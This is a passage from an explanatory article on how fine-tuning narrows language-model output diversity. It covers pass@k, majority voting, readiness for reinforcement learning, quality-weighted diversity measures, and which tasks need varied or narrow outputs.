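$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_t$$

In their experiments, the averaged model matched or beat the last checkpoint's pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k. The averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, when it had several attempts per problem and a way of choosing among them. Averaging takes almost no compute, but it requires a saved early checkpoint.

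The problem was milder in a larger model with broader data. Dang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114k, whose responses come from DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on 30 competition problems. Pass@16 and pass@32 didn't fall, though they rose more slowly later in training.

More SFT doesn't always lower pass@k in small models either. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Increasing training from 1 to 5.8 epochs raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187 and pass@10 from 0.663 to 0.700.

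How a dataset distributes its variety across problems may explain some of these differences. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on GSM8K problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. When each problem had solutions of only one kind, pass@1 rose but pass@k at large $k$ eventually fell sharply, whereas pass@k stayed nearly stable when each problem had both kinds.

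This result matters for datasets that, like Schaffelder and Gatt's, assign each prompt to one of several generators. With repeated training, the models became confident about which style to use for each question, apparently from irrelevant cues, rather than learning a mixture of both styles. A model trained on a dataset with several styles therefore may not produce several styles for a given prompt.

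A fine-tuned model can still produce some of the answers it seems to have lost. Nguyen and colleagues made their fine-tuned models begin each solution with one of eight likely first tokens, which recovered part of the lost pass@k. This method worked better than raising the temperature, especially for 8 to 32 attempts.

Board games are another test, because a position can have several equally good moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that SFT improved accuracy but often narrowed the model's choice of moves more than the accuracy gain required. Training on several optimal moves per position preserved some of the variety, with similar performance.

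### When the answers go to a vote

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. It needs no checker, but it only works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

Model B's score under voting depends heavily on whether its wrong answers agree. If they are all different, two correct answers out of sixteen are enough to win, and voting solves about 97% of problems. If every wrong answer to a problem is the same, the correct answer needs nine votes to win outright, which happens on fewer than 3% of problems. Pass@16 is 0.997 in both cases. Voting doesn't change Model A's score.

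On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers improved Olmo 3's Think model by only 0.4%, compared with 24% for the base model. They attribute the small gain to the similarity of Think's correct answers. But voting counts only final answers, and all correct responses to a GSM8K question have the same final answer, however varied their reasoning. Think also had less room to improve, because it already scored 93% without voting, which the base model did not reach even with voting.

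Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. Two Olmo 3 models each solved about 49% of algebra problems in one attempt. Voting improved accuracy by 15% for the model with more varied correct responses and by 7% for the other. Greater variety probably helped here because it also spread out the wrong answers.

Voting can make a model less accurate when its most common answer is wrong. It lowered every Olmo 3 model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small model families on 198 difficult science questions, and voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 57% of them for one family and 66% for the other. Average accuracy can still rise when voting hurts most questions. For example, if voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0 on 60% of questions and raises it from 0.6 to 1 on the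 other 40%, the average rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

The harm from more similar errors also doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefit of making fewer errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike, but also left 2.7 times fewer problems where answer diversity decides the vote. It found no clear net penalty for voting.

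Agreement between samples can also indicate when to trust an answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of four models, though they then answered only 54–62% of questions. On 5.5–10% of tasks, the models consistently gave the same wrong answer. This filter would be useless for a model whose runs nearly always agree, because it would reject almost no answers.

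### What later reinforcement learning needs

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the group provides no training signal.

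With groups of eight, Model A would learn nothing, because it always succeeds or always fails on a given problem. Model B would have both successes and failures in 94% of groups. Model B is therefore a much better starting point, even though its single-attempt accuracy is half of Model A's.

Aphale and Liu applied GRPO to each of their checkpoints. The Qwen checkpoint with the most SFT had the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning, but its pass@10 peaked at 0.48 during it, compared with 0.81 for the checkpoint with the least SFT. In a final evaluation with more samples per problem, the gap was much smaller (0.55 against 0.60), though the checkpoint with the most SFT still came last. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show this reversal. Its success rate before reinforcement learning was at least 35%, well above 8.3%, the rate below which most groups of eight attempts would contain no correct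 one.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that involved training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, supports the general warning. For Llama3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large $k$ and the loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors.

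Developers can also do too little SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports pass@1 on MATH-500 and the gap between pass@k and pass@1 for three checkpoints. Adding the two gives a pass@k of 23.4% after too little SFT, 30.5% after a moderate amount and 27.0% after too much. Pass@1, however, was highest for the checkpoint with too much SFT. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results after reinforcement learning peaked when SFT had run for about 3,000 of 4,000 steps.

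*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses pass@k and response length to choose the checkpoint. A later checkpoint with higher pass@1 was harder to train further. Developers can also have the model attempt each training problem eight times before reinforcement learning and count how many problems it solves only some of the time.

### Stories and contested questions

Variety is part of what people want from open-ended writing, but judging responses one or two at a time doesn't measure it. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's stories in over 97% of comparisons, even though 16 stories for the same prompt had become much more alike. The final models are better for someone who wants one good story, but they may not be better for a writer looking for ideas or a website that publishes a thousand such stories.

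Contested questions need a different test. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, SFT removed 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on the Think route. Karouzos and colleagues note that such scores can't show which viewpoints disappeared. A model that argues for a random side each time would score as more diverse than one that always gives the same fair summary of several positions. The summary is probably better for someone seeking information, but a model used to simulate a population's opinions should give answers that match the spread of opinion among real people.

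### Counting only good outputs

Because garbled text can score as diverse, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only good outputs and call the result effective semantic diversity. For $K$ outputs, it is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid outputs}}{K}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 do different things. Its score is $8/32 = 0.25$. If a tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 work and do 12 different things between them, its score is $12/32 = 0.375$. The tuned model repeats itself more among its working programs but still gives the user more distinct ones.

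Shypula and colleagues tested this on 108 open-ended programming prompts. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input, and they counted two programs as having the same meaning if they returned the same values. Preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than base models. They also had more than SFT models overall, mainly because of the models trained with reinforcement learning. But among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Validity is a low standard here, since a program can run without doing anything useful.

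A judge model scored the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The researchers multiplied each pair's difference by both stories' quality scores, then averaged the results. The table shows scores out of 100 for models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
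| Tulu 3, after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training (DPO) | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The later Tulu models look about twice as diverse as the base model when the measure accounts for quality, but much less diverse when it ignores quality. They have no advantage over the SFT version. The paper's statistical summary shows a large advantage for preference-tuned models over SFT models on stories, but its raw scores don't. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse than the base model on effective diversity, so preference tuning doesn't guarantee an improvement.

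The weight given to quality strongly affects the ranking. Tulu's quality score rose by about half between SFT and reinforcement learning. Each pair's difference is multiplied by two quality scores, so the weight increased by a factor of 2.4, which cancelled out a 59% fall in the difference between stories. A developer should therefore base the quality threshold on what users would accept, and also report quality and diversity separately.

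### When narrow outputs are what the user wants

Narrower outputs can be an improvement for tasks with one correct answer, such as extracting the date from an invoice, assigning a support request to a category, or answering a factual question. If two runs return different dates for the same invoice, at least one is wrong, so variety between samples in tasks like these is mostly error. Part of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost, for example, consisted of wrong answers.

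Keeping a model's outputs varied can also mean giving up useful training. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity but scored 49% on following checkable instructions, compared with 79% for Think. On two sets of news articles, the base model's summaries won 26–48% of a judge's comparisons, while the Think and Instruct models' summaries won 83–95%. A developer who needs one reliable summary has little reason to prefer the base model.

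A developer can get consistent outputs even from a varied model by always taking its most likely answer, whereas recovering lost alternatives from a narrow model is harder. Narrowing can also make a model's confidence less informative. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a navigation task, a fine-tuned model became highly confident in wrong paths as well as right ones. This matters if a system sends uncertain cases to a person. Variety also matters if the outputs will later be used as training data.

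The table matches common uses with the diversity they need and the measure to watch.

| Use | Diversity needed | Measure to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to a maths or coding problem | None between samples | Accuracy with the settings users will get |
| Several attempts with a reliable checker | Different approaches to problems the model often fails | Pass@k at the number of attempts the developer can afford |
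| Majority voting | Wrong answers that differ from one another | Accuracy after voting, compared with one attempt |
| Reinforcement learning after SFT | Successes and failures on the same problem | Share of problems with mixed results, and pass@k at large $k$ |
| Extraction and classification | None between samples | Accuracy, and whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Stories, names and brainstorming | Different good ideas for the same prompt | Number of distinct responses above a quality threshold |
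| Explaining contested questions | Several viewpoints within a response | Share of the main viewpoints that each response covers fairly |
| Simulating survey respondents | The same spread of answers as among people | Collision ratio and total variation distance |
| Generating training data | Variety across the dataset that still fits the task | Pooled diversity, fidelity and the accuracy of a small model trained on a sample |
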